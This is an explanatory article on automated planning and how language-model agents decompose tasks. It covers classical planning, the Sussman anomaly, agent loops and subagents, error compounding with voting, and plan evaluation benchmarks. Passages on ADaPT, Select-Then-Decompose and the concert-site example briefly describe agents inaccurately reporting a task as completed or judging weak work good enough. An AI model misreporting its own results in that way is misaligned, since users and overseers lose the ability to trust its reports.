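# Whether AI Systems Understand the Tasks They Plan, and How Their Planning Compares with Human Performance

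## What are plans and subproblems, and why is dividing a task hard?

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with choosing actions in advance. A planning program starts with a description of a situation, a set of available actions and a goal, and looks for a sequence of actions that leads from the situation to the goal. *Introduction to AI Planning* (Aiello and Georgievski, 2024) dates the field to about 1966, when researchers wanted to give a wheeled robot some autonomy. For decades, planning programs were search programs, and people had to describe each problem to them in a formal language. People now also give planning tasks to language models, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These systems can split a large job into parts, write a plan and carry it out, sometimes over hundreds of steps. Researchers disagree about whether such a system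 understands the job, and it is not obvious how to compare its planning with a person's. Both questions require an exact definition of a plan, which comes from the older search programs.

### States, actions and valid plans

*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2026) illustrates planning terms with a delivery. In a slightly fuller version of that example, a truck and a package are both in Paris, the truck can drive between Paris and London, and the package must reach London.

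A *state* is a set of facts that describes the situation at one moment. The initial state includes where the truck and the package are and which cities have a road between them. An *action* changes the state. Its *preconditions* are the facts that must hold before the action is possible, and its *effects* are the facts that it adds or deletes. Loading the package in Paris requires the truck and the package to be there. It adds the fact that the package is in the truck and deletes the fact that the package is in Paris. The *goal* is also a set of facts. Here it contains only the fact that the package is in London, so the truck can end up anywhere.

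A *plan* is a sequence of actions for turning the initial state into one where the goal holds, such as "load, drive to London, unload". A plan is *valid* if every action is possible when its turn comes and the goal holds at the end. "Drive, load, unload" is not valid because the package is still in Paris when the truck tries to load it in London. "Load, drive" is not valid either, because although both actions are possible, the package is still in the truck at the end.

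Aiello and Georgievski put this in set notation. An action *a* is possible in a state *s* when pre(*a*) ⊆ *s*, meaning that the state contains all the action's preconditions. The action then produces the state (*s* ∪ add(*a*)) \ del(*a*), which is the old facts plus the added ones, minus the deleted ones. A program called a validator can check a plan by applying these rules to each action in order and testing whether the final state contains every fact in the goal. It works the same way regardless of where the plan came from.

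Planning researchers usually write such problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which Drew McDermott and colleagues first developed in 1998 for a planning competition. A PDDL problem has two files. The domain file defines the types of object, the possible relations between them and the actions. The task file lists the particular objects, the initial state and the goal. Driving could look like this:

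```
(:action drive
  :parameters (?t - truck ?from ?to - city)
  :precondition (and (at ?t ?from)
                     (connected ?from ?to))
  :effect (and (at ?t ?to)
               (not (at ?t ?from))))
```

The names with question marks are placeholders, so these few lines cover every truck and every pair of cities. The problem can still be large. Aiello and Georgievski calculate that with 250 trucks, 250 containers and 720 locations, a single "load" action stands for 45 million possible actions.

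The definitions also depend on assumptions that a real truck driver can't make. In *classical planning*, the planner knows the whole initial state, each action has exactly one outcome, and nothing changes except through the planner's own actions.

### Any plan or the shortest plan

If the truck drives to London and back before it picks up the package, the resulting five-action plan is still valid but needlessly long. Finding the shortest plan can be much harder than finding any valid plan.

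The blocks world, a standard test problem, shows the difference. The planner has a table and some blocks, and moves one block at a time, either to the table or onto another block. Both the block being moved and the block it is placed on must have nothing on top of them. If the plan's length doesn't matter, every problem is easy. The planner can put all the blocks on the table, then build the required towers from the bottom up, moving no block more than twice. Finding the shortest plan, however, is NP-hard. Nau (1993), in *Enabling-Condition Interactions and Finding Good Plans*, takes this result from earlier work with Naresh Gupta. Roughly, it means that no known method can solve every case without the computing time growing extremely fast as the number of blocks increases.

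For classical planning in general, even finding any plan is hard in the worst case. Aiello and Georgievski add that worst cases may reveal very little about the problems typical of a particular domain, so researchers also test planners on benchmark problems.

### The Sussman anomaly

An obvious way to deal with a hard problem is to divide it. A *subproblem* is a smaller task whose solution should contribute to solving the whole, and a *decomposition* is the division of a task into subproblems, including their order and dependencies. Designers of early planning programs assumed, at least as a starting point, that a program could solve the subproblems one after another. The best-known case that challenges this assumption involves only three blocks. Gerald Sussman discussed it in the thesis *A Computational Model of Skill Acquisition* (1973), which introduced HACKER, a problem-solving program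 that improved with practice.

Block C is on block A, and A and B are on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C, which seems to split neatly into those two subgoals.

Suppose the planner begins with "A on B". C is in the way, so the planner moves it to the table and then puts A on B, which achieves the subgoal. But now B has to go onto C, and B can't move while A is on top of it. The planner has to take A off again, undoing the first subgoal, then put B on C and A back on B. The whole sequence takes five moves.

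Starting with "B on C" also forces the planner to undo its first subgoal, even though building the tower from the bottom seems more sensible. Both blocks are clear, so putting B on C takes one move, but C is still on A, so A is now under two blocks. To free A, the planner has to take B off C and move C to the table. If it then puts B back on C and A on B, it has again used five moves. According to Nau, this was the best plan that earlier planning procedures could generate. If the planner puts A on B before restoring "B on C", it has to take A off again, and the total rises to seven.

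Three moves are enough:

| Move | Position afterwards | Subgoal that the move serves |
|---|---|---|
| C to the table | All three blocks on the table | A on B (the move frees A) |
| B onto C | B on C, A on the table | B on C |
| A onto B | A on B, B on C | A on B |

No plan can be shorter, since each block has to move at least once. The solution begins with a step toward "A on B", then achieves "B on C", and then finishes "A on B". A planner that completes one subgoal before starting the other cannot find this solution, whichever subgoal it starts with. Moving C to the table is unnecessary for "B on C" alone, because B could go onto C where C already was.

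Tate (1975), in *Interacting Goals and Their Use*, traced how two programs handled the problem. STRIPS, a planner from the Stanford Research Institute, achieved "A on B" but did not check whether it still held afterward. It then worked on "B on C" and had to achieve "A on B" a second time. HACKER recorded the subgoals it had achieved, so it detected the conflict and reversed the order. This led to another conflict, but HACKER proceeded despite the violation and produced the same result as STRIPS. Tate's own program, INTERPLAN, used the conflicts to guide its search. After both orders failed, it moved one precondition of "A on B", that A must be clear, ahead of "B on C". This produced the three-move plan.

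According to Nau, the two extra moves would not matter to someone who didn't care about the quality of the plan. A planner can always move blocks back, but it can't always undo a step in Tate's other example, which is swapping the values in two registers (storage slots) of a computer. Copying one value into the other register destroys the value that was there, and no later step can recover it unless the program saved it somewhere first.

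Work on one subproblem can also help with another. Nau describes a man who lives two miles from a bakery and two miles from a dairy, with one mile between the shops. Buying bread and milk on separate trips takes eight miles, while a single round trip takes five. Similarly, a parachute drop may be the cheapest way to get food to a site, but if other equipment for that site needs a plane to land anyway, the food should go on that plane. The best way to deliver the food alone is then not part of the best overall plan.

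These helpful interactions cause more difficulty than conflicts do when the aim is a short plan. Nau reports that they, rather than conflicts like Sussman's, make the shortest blocks-world plan NP-hard to find. Several groups of blocks can be stuck at once, with the blocks in each group in each other's way. Moving one block aside may free some groups and moving another may free others, and it's unclear which move is better. If actions never delete facts and never require a fact to be absent, a planner can find a valid plan quickly by treating each subgoal separately. Finding the shortest plan is still hard, because planning separately misses steps that subgoals could share. A good decomposition therefore depends on how the parts interact as well as on the goal, and a planner often can't determine how they interact until it has worked on them.

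### From the General Problem Solver to task networks

The idea of working through subgoals is older than STRIPS. *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (Newell and Simon, 1958) presented the General Problem Solver, which used *means-ends analysis*. The program compared the current state with the goal, picked a difference and looked for an action that would reduce it. If the action wasn't possible yet, making it possible became a new subgoal, and the process repeated. STRIPS and HACKER both worked this way.

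Later researchers tried to avoid fixing the order of actions too early. Sacerdoti (1975), in *The Nonlinear Nature of Plans*, represented a plan as a partial ordering, which leaves two actions unordered until there is a reason to put one first. Waldinger (1981), in *Achieving Several Goals Simultaneously*, proposed making a plan for one goal and then modifying it to achieve a second goal as well.

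*Hierarchical task networks* (HTNs) put knowledge about decomposition into the planner's input. As Rizzo, Muñoz-Avila and Aha (2026) define them in *Hierarchical Task Network planning in the Goal Lifecycle*, the planner receives a sequence of tasks and, for each compound task, one or more *methods*. Each method lists subtasks and the conditions under which it applies. The planner keeps replacing tasks with subtasks until only directly executable actions are left. In one of their examples, a boat looks for tsunami survivors around a group of islands, and the task "explore the coast" has two methods. One sends the boat all the way around if it hasn't explored the coast yet, and the other covers only the rest if it has explored part of it. Interactions between tasks still matter in this approach. Nonlin, an early planner that *An Overview of Hierarchical Task Network Planning* (2014) describes,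 checks for them when it expands a task into a list of smaller ones.

But a designer has to write the methods, and the planner applies that designer's knowledge of how to divide up a rescue. Rizzo and colleagues mention a hybrid system, ChatHTN, that queries ChatGPT for a decomposition when no suitable method exists.

### Language models, reasoning models and agents

ChatGPT runs on a *language model*, which developers train on a very large amount of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). The model writes an answer one token at a time, and it writes a plan the same way. Corrêa and colleagues note that there is no guarantee that the plan is valid, or that the model will find a plan when one exists. Classical planners, which are search programs that work from formal descriptions without a language model, can offer these guarantees.

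A *reasoning model* is a language model trained to write out long intermediate reasoning before it answers. On the blocks problem, it might write a first attempt that runs into the conflict and then a second that avoids it. In Corrêa and colleagues' tests, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 reasoning tokens on a single planning problem.

An *agent* is a language model that works in a loop. The model chooses an action, a tool such as a web browser or command line executes it, and the model receives the result before choosing again. An agent in charge of the Paris delivery could look up the truck, find that it has broken down and book another. So an agent doesn't need a complete plan at the start, and it can keep going when the assumptions of classical planning fail.

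The *harness* is the software around the model that supplies its tools, memory and instructions. If an engineer has written a list of subtasks into the harness, the engineer deserves credit for part of the decomposition, much as in an HTN. Corrêa and colleagues gave their models no tools and one attempt at each problem, so their results apply to models, not agents.

Suppose a system returns the three-move solution to Sussman's problem. Anyone can check that the plan works by simulating the three moves, whatever produced it. But this check doesn't show how the system produced the plan. A classical planner may have searched through possible moves, and an HTN planner may have applied a method that its designer wrote for such cases. A language model may have worked out the order, or, since the anomaly is a textbook example, it may have reproduced a solution from its training text. A correct plan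 also doesn't show whether the system understands the task, and there is no agreed test for that. Nor would a clumsy plan show a lack of understanding, because a person who knows what a tower is can still put A on B first and have to take it off again.

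## How do language-model agents break a task into subproblems?

In a hierarchical task network, a person writes the methods for dividing up a task. A language model can usually divide up a task on request, even one that nobody has written a method for, because its training text contains so many recipes, manuals and project plans. In 2022, researchers got language models to do this by adding a sentence to a question. By 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were selling agents that hand parts of a job to other agents.

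### Early prompting methods

The first methods changed only the *prompt*, the text that the model receives. In *chain-of-thought* prompting, the model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. One version from 2022 adds "Let's think step by step" to the question. *Select-Then-Decompose* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested it on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The model solved 33% of a set of elementary-school word problems when asked for only the final answer, and 93% with chain-of-thought.

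The intermediate steps help because everything the model writes becomes part of the text it uses to predict the next word. In one of the problems, a woman gets 16 duck eggs a day, uses 3 and then 4 of them, and sells the rest for $2 each. Once the model has written that 9 eggs are left, it only has to multiply 9 by $2.

*Plan-and-solve* prompting has the model write a numbered plan and then the solution in a single answer. On the same word problems, it did no better than chain-of-thought. *Least-to-most* prompting, also from 2022, uses several calls to the model. The first call produces a list of simpler subproblems. The model then solves them in order, and each answer is added to the prompt for the next one. *Plan-and-execute* methods work in much the same way. In some of them, the plan is a graph instead of a list and shows which subtasks depend on others. Subtasks that don't depend on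 each other can then run at the same time, much as Sacerdoti's partial orderings left some actions unordered.

Plan-and-solve, least-to-most and plan-and-execute all decompose the task before the first result comes in, whereas *ReAct* (short for "reasoning and acting") chooses one subtask at a time. The model writes a short thought, takes an action such as a web search, and reads the result before writing the next thought. The agent loop from the previous section has the same form. The weakness of this approach is that the overall plan is only implicit, so the model has to keep track of it while choosing each small step, even as the record of past steps gets longer.

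### Splitting a task only after a failure

Prasad, Koller and colleagues (2023), in *ADaPT*, looked for a middle way between a fixed plan and no plan. Their method, "as-needed decomposition and planning", uses a language model in two roles. The executor acts step by step, as in ReAct, and the planner divides tasks. A short control program connects them:

1. The executor attempts the whole task and ends by reporting "task completed" or "task failed".
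2. If it reports failure, the planner writes a short plan, typically of three to five subtasks, and joins them with AND (all must succeed) or OR (one success is enough).
3. The program treats each subtask as a new task and goes back to step 1, until it reaches a maximum depth.

One example is putting a clean mug on a desk in an unfamiliar house. The executor fails at the whole task, so the planner divides it into finding a mug, cleaning it and putting it on the desk. If the executor can't find a mug, the planner splits that subtask into two alternatives, looking on the countertop or looking in the cabinet. Nobody could have known in advance whether finding a mug would need its own plan, because there might be a mug in the first place the executor looks.

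Prasad and colleagues tested the method with GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, in three text environments: a simulated household, a simulated online shop and a crafting game with recipes from Minecraft. They compared it with other methods, including Reflexion, which makes the model write down what went wrong and then restart the whole task.

| Method | Household | Shop | Crafting |
|---|---|---|---|
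| ReAct | 43.3% | 32% | 19% |
| Plan-and-execute | 43.3% | 17% | 27% |
| Reflexion | 57.5% | 35% | 32% |
| ADaPT | 71.6% | 44% | 52% |

On the shopping tasks, agents did much worse with a fixed plan than with no explicit plan. Extra attempts don't explain ADaPT's lead. ADaPT used about as many model calls as Reflexion, and ReAct scored 15% on the crafting tasks when allowed to retry, lower than without retries. ADaPT also split harder tasks more deeply. Its successful runs averaged 1.9 levels of splitting for recipes with two levels of ingredients and 2.8 for recipes with three.

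The method depends on the executor to report correctly whether it succeeded. If the executor wrongly reports "task completed", the planner never splits the task. In these environments the reports closely matched the true outcomes, but Prasad and colleagues cite other research in which language models judged their own work poorly.

### A software task in an agent loop

Recent agents don't need a special prompt to start dividing a task. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes a user asking Codex, OpenAI's software agent, to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file, without mentioning steps. The model first outputs some reasoning and a request to run a command that displays the file.

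Codex's harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and calls the model again. This repeats until the model writes a message to the user instead of requesting another tool. One of the tools that the harness offers is *update_plan*, with which the model can write down a task plan or change it later. (Whether a model's later steps really follow from its written plan is a separate question.)

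Suppose a user asks an agent like this to add a date filter to a concert website, so that visitors can list only the concerts after a chosen day. This example is fictional, but the loop works as Bolin describes. The model requests the relevant files, and then writes a plan:

1. Add a date filter to the function that fetches concerts from the database.
2. Add a date box to the page and pass the chosen date to that function.
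3. Write tests and run them.

Step 2 depends on step 1, because the page has to send the date in the form that the function expects. Step 3 depends on both. The model edits the function and the page, then runs its tests. One test fails because a search for concerts after 1 June 2026 returned a concert on 31 December 2025.

The harness adds the failure message to the prompt, and the model outputs a request for some stored records. The database holds dates as text with the day first. The filter compares them character by character, so "31/12/2025" counts as later than "01/06/2026".

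Rewriting the filter wouldn't help, because the plan lacks a subproblem, which is to convert the stored dates to the year-first form the filter needs. But a search of the project shows that the weekly newsletter program reads the same dates, and converting them would break it. The revised plan is to back up the database, convert the dates, change the newsletter program and the date box to match, and run the tests again. As in Sussman's three-block problem, the trouble came from an interaction between the parts, and here the agent found it only after starting work. The backup matters for the same reason as in Tate's register example, since a faulty conversion could destroy the original dates.

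The failed test led to the new plan. If the model had tested the filter only with dates from a single month, the tests would have passed, and the model would have told the user that the filter was ready. The loop would then have ended, because the harness ends a turn when the model writes its closing message, whether or not the work is correct.

### Handing subtasks to other agents

Each command and its output lengthen the prompt, and a model can handle only a limited number of tokens in one call, a limit called its *context window*. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in one turn and use up the window, so Codex replaces a long history with a shorter version. According to *Subagents*, OpenAI's May 2026 Codex documentation, a session can also become less reliable well before the window is full, as test logs and other intermediate output bury the useful information.

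Current products give a subtask to a *subagent*, which is another run of a language model with its own context window. Anthropic describes the steps in its documentation for Claude Code, its software agent, as of November 2026. The main model compares the task with short descriptions of the available subagents and decides whether to delegate. To delegate, it writes a message that summarizes the subtask. The subagent normally starts without access to the earlier conversation or to the files that the main model has read. It returns a summary of its work, and its intermediate output never enters the main model's prompt.

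A subagent can divide its own task further and start more subagents, by default up to three layers below the main conversation. In one of Anthropic's examples, a subagent reviews code and starts a separate subagent to verify each problem it finds. By default, up to 20 subagents can run at once.

OpenAI's products moved toward automatic delegation during 2026. In May, Codex was supposed to start subagents only when the user explicitly asked for them. In June, *Codex CLI v0.142 Delegation Modes and Token Budgets* (Vaughan, 2026) described new settings for how freely Codex could delegate, along with budgets that stop a run once its agents have used a set number of tokens. OpenAI's *Multi-agent*, from July, explains that when developers building on the company's models turn on the multi-agent feature, the main agent may start a tree of subagents and must combine their answers.

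Both companies advise against delegating everything. OpenAI's developer guide to the multi-agent feature recommends subagents for independent tasks, such as reviewing separate documents, and advises keeping short tasks and dependent steps with the main agent. Anthropic recommends using the main conversation when planning, implementation and testing share a lot of context. On the concert website, a subagent could safely search for other programs that read the dates. Giving one subagent the date conversion and another the filter would be riskier, because the second might not be told that the format was changing.

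Developers sometimes divide the task for the model. In OpenAI's sample code for summarizing two sets of release notes, the developer's instructions assign one subagent to each set and direct the main agent to combine the results, so the model only has to carry out the division. With Claude Code, people can write the descriptions of specialized subagents, and the model decides when a task fits one of them.

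### How errors accumulate

Even a good decomposition can fail because it is long. Suppose a task has *n* steps, each step succeeds with probability *p* independently of the others, and a single failure makes the whole task fail. The probability that the task succeeds is then *p*ⁿ. With *p* = 0.99 and 100 steps, this is about 37%. With 1,000 steps, it is about 1 in 23,000.

The formula applies only to an agent that never corrects a mistake, and the agent in the concert example did correct one. Suppose a test after each step catches every error, and the agent then gets one more attempt. The step now fails only if both attempts fail, and the probability of that is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. The 100-step task then succeeds 99% of the time. If the test catches only nine errors out of ten, the task succeeds about 90% of the time, and most of the remaining failures come from errors that the test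 missed.

Where no test exists, the system can ask the model the same question several times and let the answers vote. One such rule keeps asking until one answer is *k* votes ahead of any other. In the simplest case there is one right answer, with probability *p*, and one wrong answer, with probability 1 − *p*. Take any series of votes that ends with the right answer ahead by *k*. If every vote in it were reversed, the wrong answer would win by *k* instead. The two series have the same probability except for *k* votes, so the first is (*p*/(1 − *p*))ᵏ times as likely as the second. The right answer therefore wins with probability

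*p*ᵏ / (*p*ᵏ + (1 − *p*)ᵏ).

When *p* is 0.99, the odds in favor of the right answer are 99 to 1 for a single vote, 9,801 to 1 for a lead of two, and 970,299 to 1 for a lead of three. The chances for a whole task are as follows:

| Rule for each step | 100 steps | 1 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| One answer, no vote | 37% | practically zero |
| Lead of 2 | 99% | practically zero |
| Lead of 3 | 99.99% | 36% |
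| Lead of 4 | 99.9999% | 99% |

Voting helps only if the right answer is more likely than the wrong one. Otherwise, voting makes the wrong answer more likely to win. The errors also have to be independent. If the model misreads a situation in the same way every time, asking again produces more votes for the same mistake.

### A million steps without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used this kind of voting in a system called MAKER, described in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. The task was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of different-sized disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *D* disks takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves, so 20 disks need 1,048,575 moves. In earlier experiments, reasoning models that had to solve the puzzle in one go usually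 succeeded with up to five or six disks (31 or 63 moves), but their success rate fell to zero as more disks were added.

MAKER divided the task as finely as possible, with one disk move per subproblem. For each move, a fresh call to the model received the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The model had to return the next move and the resulting position, which were then given to the next call. The model was GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model that does not reason at length before answering.

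An answer won once it was three votes ahead, so every move took at least three calls to the model. The system also threw out any answer that was in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens, because trial runs had shown that such answers were often a sign of confusion. In one such answer, the model treated a disk as movable although another disk lay on top of it, found three legal moves where there should have been one, and repeated itself until it ran out of tokens. The model was wrong in about one in 1,000 answers of typical length, but in roughly one in ten answers longer than about 700 tokens.

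All 1,048,575 moves in the full run were correct, but move 10,241 needed 18 rounds of voting. In the wrong answers that Meyerson and colleagues print for that move, the model overlooked the same small disk and chose the same illegal move, but described two different resulting positions. Votes counted together only if they matched exactly, so the votes for this mistake were split between two candidates. The researchers treat such correlated errors as an unsolved problem for tasks less uniform than this one.

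Voting stayed affordable because the subproblems were small. If each agent had to make ten moves, two answers would agree only when all ten moves matched. According to the researchers' formula, the cost grows exponentially with the number of moves per agent. At 99% accuracy per move, and with the same required lead, 100 moves per agent would cost about 2.7 times as much as one move per agent, and 1,000 would cost about 23,000 times as much. With one move per agent, the required lead rises only with the logarithm of the number of moves in the task, so very long tasks remain feasible.

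But Meyerson and colleagues chose the decomposition themselves. They defined a step as one disk move and gave the model a complete strategy in the prompt, which was to alternate between moving the smallest disk one peg clockwise and making the only legal move that doesn't involve it. They acknowledge that a short conventional program could follow the same rule. They were testing whether models could execute a known procedure, and they leave open how a system could find a suitable decomposition on its own. The run is therefore strong evidence that cheap, unreliable steps can be combined into a reliable process, but it provides little evidence about planning, because the rule determined every move.

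In a smaller experiment, the same team let the model divide the task itself. Some agents proposed ways to split a multiplication into two simpler tasks, others voted on the proposals, and the process repeated on each part. With enough votes, the system solved all the test problems with five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with six-digit numbers. However, multiplication has well-known decompositions, and it isn't clear how many practical tasks divide into pieces small enough to vote on.

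### When splitting a task costs more than it gains

Each separate call needs its own prompt, which usually repeats the original question and the results so far. Liu and colleagues measured how many tokens this uses. The table gives GPT-4o-mini's score with each method and, in brackets, the average number of tokens per problem. The last column shows their own method, Select-Then-Decompose.

| Task | Chain-of-thought, one call | List plan, separate calls | Graph plan, separate calls | Select-Then-Decompose |
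|---|---|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic | 93.2 (396) | 92.3 (2,443) | 90.7 (1,943) | 93.6 (517) |
| Competition mathematics | 50.7 (890) | 52.1 (10,521) | 48.1 (4,330) | 52.4 (2,560) |
| Short programs | 86.3 (725) | 83.2 (7,887) | 84.0 (3,857) | 88.6 (846) |
| Story with five trivia answers | 49.8 (591) | 62.8 (8,630) | 64.6 (3,432) | 59.2 (2,903) |
| Questions on several documents | 63.0 (1,467) | 63.2 (8,255) | 65.5 (6,600) | 65.3 (1,640) |

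For short programs, the list plan used almost 11 times as many tokens as chain-of-thought and scored three points lower. In competition mathematics, it used almost 12 times as many and gained less than 1.5 points. The story task, in which the model had to answer five trivia questions and work the answers into a story, was the exception. Both kinds of plan raised the score by at least 13 points. The questions are unrelated, so the model can answer each one separately. This fits OpenAI's later advice to delegate independent work and keep dependent steps together.

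Select-Then-Decompose aims to decompose a task only when necessary. The model reads the task and picks a method, ranging from a direct answer to a graph plan. It then solves the task and rates its confidence in the solution from 0 to 1. If the rating is below 0.7, the system tries another method, up to three attempts in total. About 85% of the final solutions came from methods that need only one call. On short programs, the system outperformed both kinds of separate-call plan at a small fraction of their cost.

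It did worse on the stories, scoring 59.2, while always using a graph plan scored 64.6. With ten trivia questions per story instead of five, the gap widened, and the scores were 55.7 and 64.1. The model probably judged some poor stories written in a single call to be good enough. ADaPT has the same weakness because it relies on self-reported success.

These results come from one small model, GPT-4o-mini, which had no external tools and could not run the programs it wrote. An agent that can run tests gets information from each step that GPT-4o-mini did not have, so it may benefit more from separate steps. However, OpenAI warned Codex users in 2026 that subagents still use more tokens than a comparable single-agent run, because each one makes its own model and tool calls.

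Liu and colleagues also varied the size of the model that wrote the plan and the size of the model that carried it out, using three models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family on the competition mathematics problems. A larger model helped in either role, but much more in carrying out the plan. On these problems, solving the subproblems limited the system more than finding them did.

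## How can a plan be judged by its results rather than its appearance?

Liu and colleagues could compare ways of dividing up a mathematics problem because each problem has a known answer, but a wedding plan has no such answer. An evaluator can compare the plan with one that a person wrote, which measures how it looks, or carry it out, in a simulation or in reality, to see whether it achieves the goal.

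### Resemblance to a human plan

In *TaskLAMA*, Yuan, Kazemi and colleagues (2024) had people break down complex everyday tasks, such as planning a wedding, into graphs with arrows showing which steps must come before others. They then measured how accurately language models could produce these breakdowns. The models were good at listing steps and beat the best alternative method by 15% to 280%, depending on the comparison, but they struggled to predict which of two steps had to come first.

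This kind of scoring compares a model's plan with one person's breakdown of the task, though many others would work. A model can lose points for including a useful step that the person forgot. It can also list nearly all the right steps but produce a plan that fails because one comes too early. The result about order therefore matters more than the result about steps, but even a plan in the correct order might fail, for example because the hall isn't free on the day.

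### The three checks of a validator

For formal planning problems, a program can test the plan directly. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) scored plans by executing them in a simulation, not by how closely their text matched a reference plan. Their validator first checks that every line is a properly written action. It then checks that the plan is valid, meaning that each action is possible when its turn comes and the goal holds at the end. A plan that fails any check gets no credit.

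Suppose that a truck is in Paris, a parcel is in Lyon, and the parcel must reach London. The task file lists two-way roads between Paris and Lyon, Paris and London, Lyon and Reims, and Reims and London. A model writes this plan:

```
(drive truck1 paris lyon)
(load parcel1 truck1 lyon)
(drive truck1 lyon london)
(unload parcel1 truck1 london)
```

It reads well. The truck fetches the parcel, takes it to London and unloads it. The validator goes through it line by line:

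| Action | Does it parse? | Do its preconditions hold? | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive from Paris to Lyon | Yes | Yes | Truck and parcel in Lyon |
| Load the parcel | Yes | Yes | Parcel in the truck, truck in Lyon |
| Drive from Lyon to London | Yes | No, the file lists no such road | None, the plan has failed |
| Unload the parcel | Yes | Never reached | None |

If the truck goes back through Paris, the plan works. A line such as "drive truck1 to london" would fail the first check because it doesn't name the starting city.

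Suppose someone scores plans by the share of their lines that also appear in a human-written plan, and the human sent the truck back through Paris. Three of the four lines in the failed plan match. A plan that goes through Reims is valid, but only three of its five lines match, so the failed plan scores higher.

A validator can only test a plan against the description it has. If the road through Reims is closed and nobody has updated that description, the validator will accept a plan that uses the road, even though the parcel won't arrive.

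### Travel plans with one mistake

Most planning tasks don't come with a PDDL file, but researchers can still write code that checks many of the conditions a plan must meet. *DeepPlanning* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) does this for travel and shopping. In each of its 120 travel tasks, an agent must write a minute-by-minute itinerary for a trip of two to seven days in China. The agent uses nine tools to look up trains, flights, hotels, restaurants and attractions in a database that averages 7,708 records per task.

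The Alibaba researchers built each task backward from a solution. They picked a trip, added wishes such as a flight after 7 a.m., and then obstacles that an agent can discover only by using the tools, such as a museum closed on the planned day. They adjusted the database until exactly one best solution remained. A language model turned the conditions into a user's request, which people then checked.

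Each itinerary gets two scores. The commonsense score covers eight categories, including opening hours, travel times and cost calculations. A plan earns one eighth of a point for each category without an error. The personalized score is 1 if the plan meets all the user's wishes and 0 otherwise. The composite score is the average of the two. A plan is fully correct only if both scores are perfect.

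The best model in the original tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort, had a composite score of 85.8 out of 100, but only 35.0% of its plans were fully correct. *HyperMCTS* (Xiao, Moudhgalya and colleagues, 2026) includes an example of an itinerary that scored 93.8 but failed because it scheduled the same attraction twice. A plan that fails one of the eight categories can still get this score, since the average of 7/8 and 1 is 0.9375.

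GPT-5.2 averaged 88.5% on the eight commonsense categories and met all the wishes in 83.3% of cases. If these successes were independent, about 31% of plans would be fully correct (0.885⁸ × 0.833), which is close to the low share it actually achieved.

Errors can instead be concentrated in fewer itineraries, as they were for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The model, added to the leaderboard on Qwen's *DeepPlanning* page in March 2026, had a lower composite score than GPT-5.2 but far more correct plans. The published averages imply that Claude's failed plans had errors in an average of 2.9 of the eight categories, compared with 1.4 for GPT-5.2's.

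Later results came from changing the software around a model, called its harness. Xiao and colleagues had an Alibaba model explore several alternative plans and reuse what it had learned from each. *HGM-Dual* (Paul, Quan and colleagues, 2026) used a second model to rewrite the harness of GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, over thousands of trial plans.

| System | Composite score | Fully correct travel plans | Source |
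|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, high effort | 85.8 | 35.0% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.6, maximum effort | 83.2 | 61.5% | Qwen |
| Qwen3.6-27B, ReAct | 74.2 | 10.4% | Xiao and colleagues |
| Qwen3.6-27B, search over plans | 85.3 | 33.8% | Xiao and colleagues |
| GPT-5.4-mini, simple harness | 76.5 | 25.0% | Paul and colleagues |
| GPT-5.4-mini, rewritten harness | 87.8 | 64.4% | Paul and colleagues |
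| Mistral Medium 3.5, simple harness | 32 | 1.6% | Paul and colleagues |
| Mistral Medium 3.5, rewritten harness | 42 | 1.6% | Paul and colleagues |

The teams used different setups, so small differences between their results mean little. The two Mistral rows show most clearly that partial credit can mislead, since the composite score rose by ten points but the model produced no more correct plans than before.

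The strict measure also has a weakness, because it treats all errors alike. A traveler could easily fix an itinerary that visits the same park twice, but might not notice one that books four people onto a flight with two free seats. Zhang and colleagues found mistakes of the second kind when they examined 140 failed runs by Claude Opus 4.5, but the most common failures were decisions that didn't fit together, such as overlapping activities.

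### Research ideas before and after the experiment

A computer can check a finished plan in DeepPlanning in moments. It can take months to find out whether a research idea works, and people usually judge the written proposal instead. *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tested how reliable those judgments are.

The team started with research ideas about language models that experts had rated in an earlier study. Some came from human researchers and others from an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. The team then recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each one an idea on a topic of their choice, without revealing its source. Nineteen carried out a human idea and 24 an AI idea. They spent an average of 103 hours each and wrote short papers on their results. They could change details of the experiments, such as the data, but not the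 proposed method. Then 58 experts reviewed the papers and code without knowing where the ideas came from.

The table gives the average ratings on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Rating | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

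The AI ideas were rated higher than the human ideas on every measure before the experiments and lower on all of them afterward. Their ratings fell significantly more than those of the human ideas. With only 43 projects, the difference afterward could be due to chance, so the study doesn't show that the human ideas were better.

The reviewers' comments suggest why. Before the experiments, they often assumed that a method would work. One wrote that an AI idea would make a solid paper if the experiments succeeded, but that it was hard to predict whether they would. Afterward, reviewers could see weak results, missing comparisons and high computing costs. Some AI ideas were also too ambitious for anyone to carry out in three months. Six of them called for studies with human judges, which the researchers replaced with automatic scoring. Leaving out these six didn't change the conclusions.

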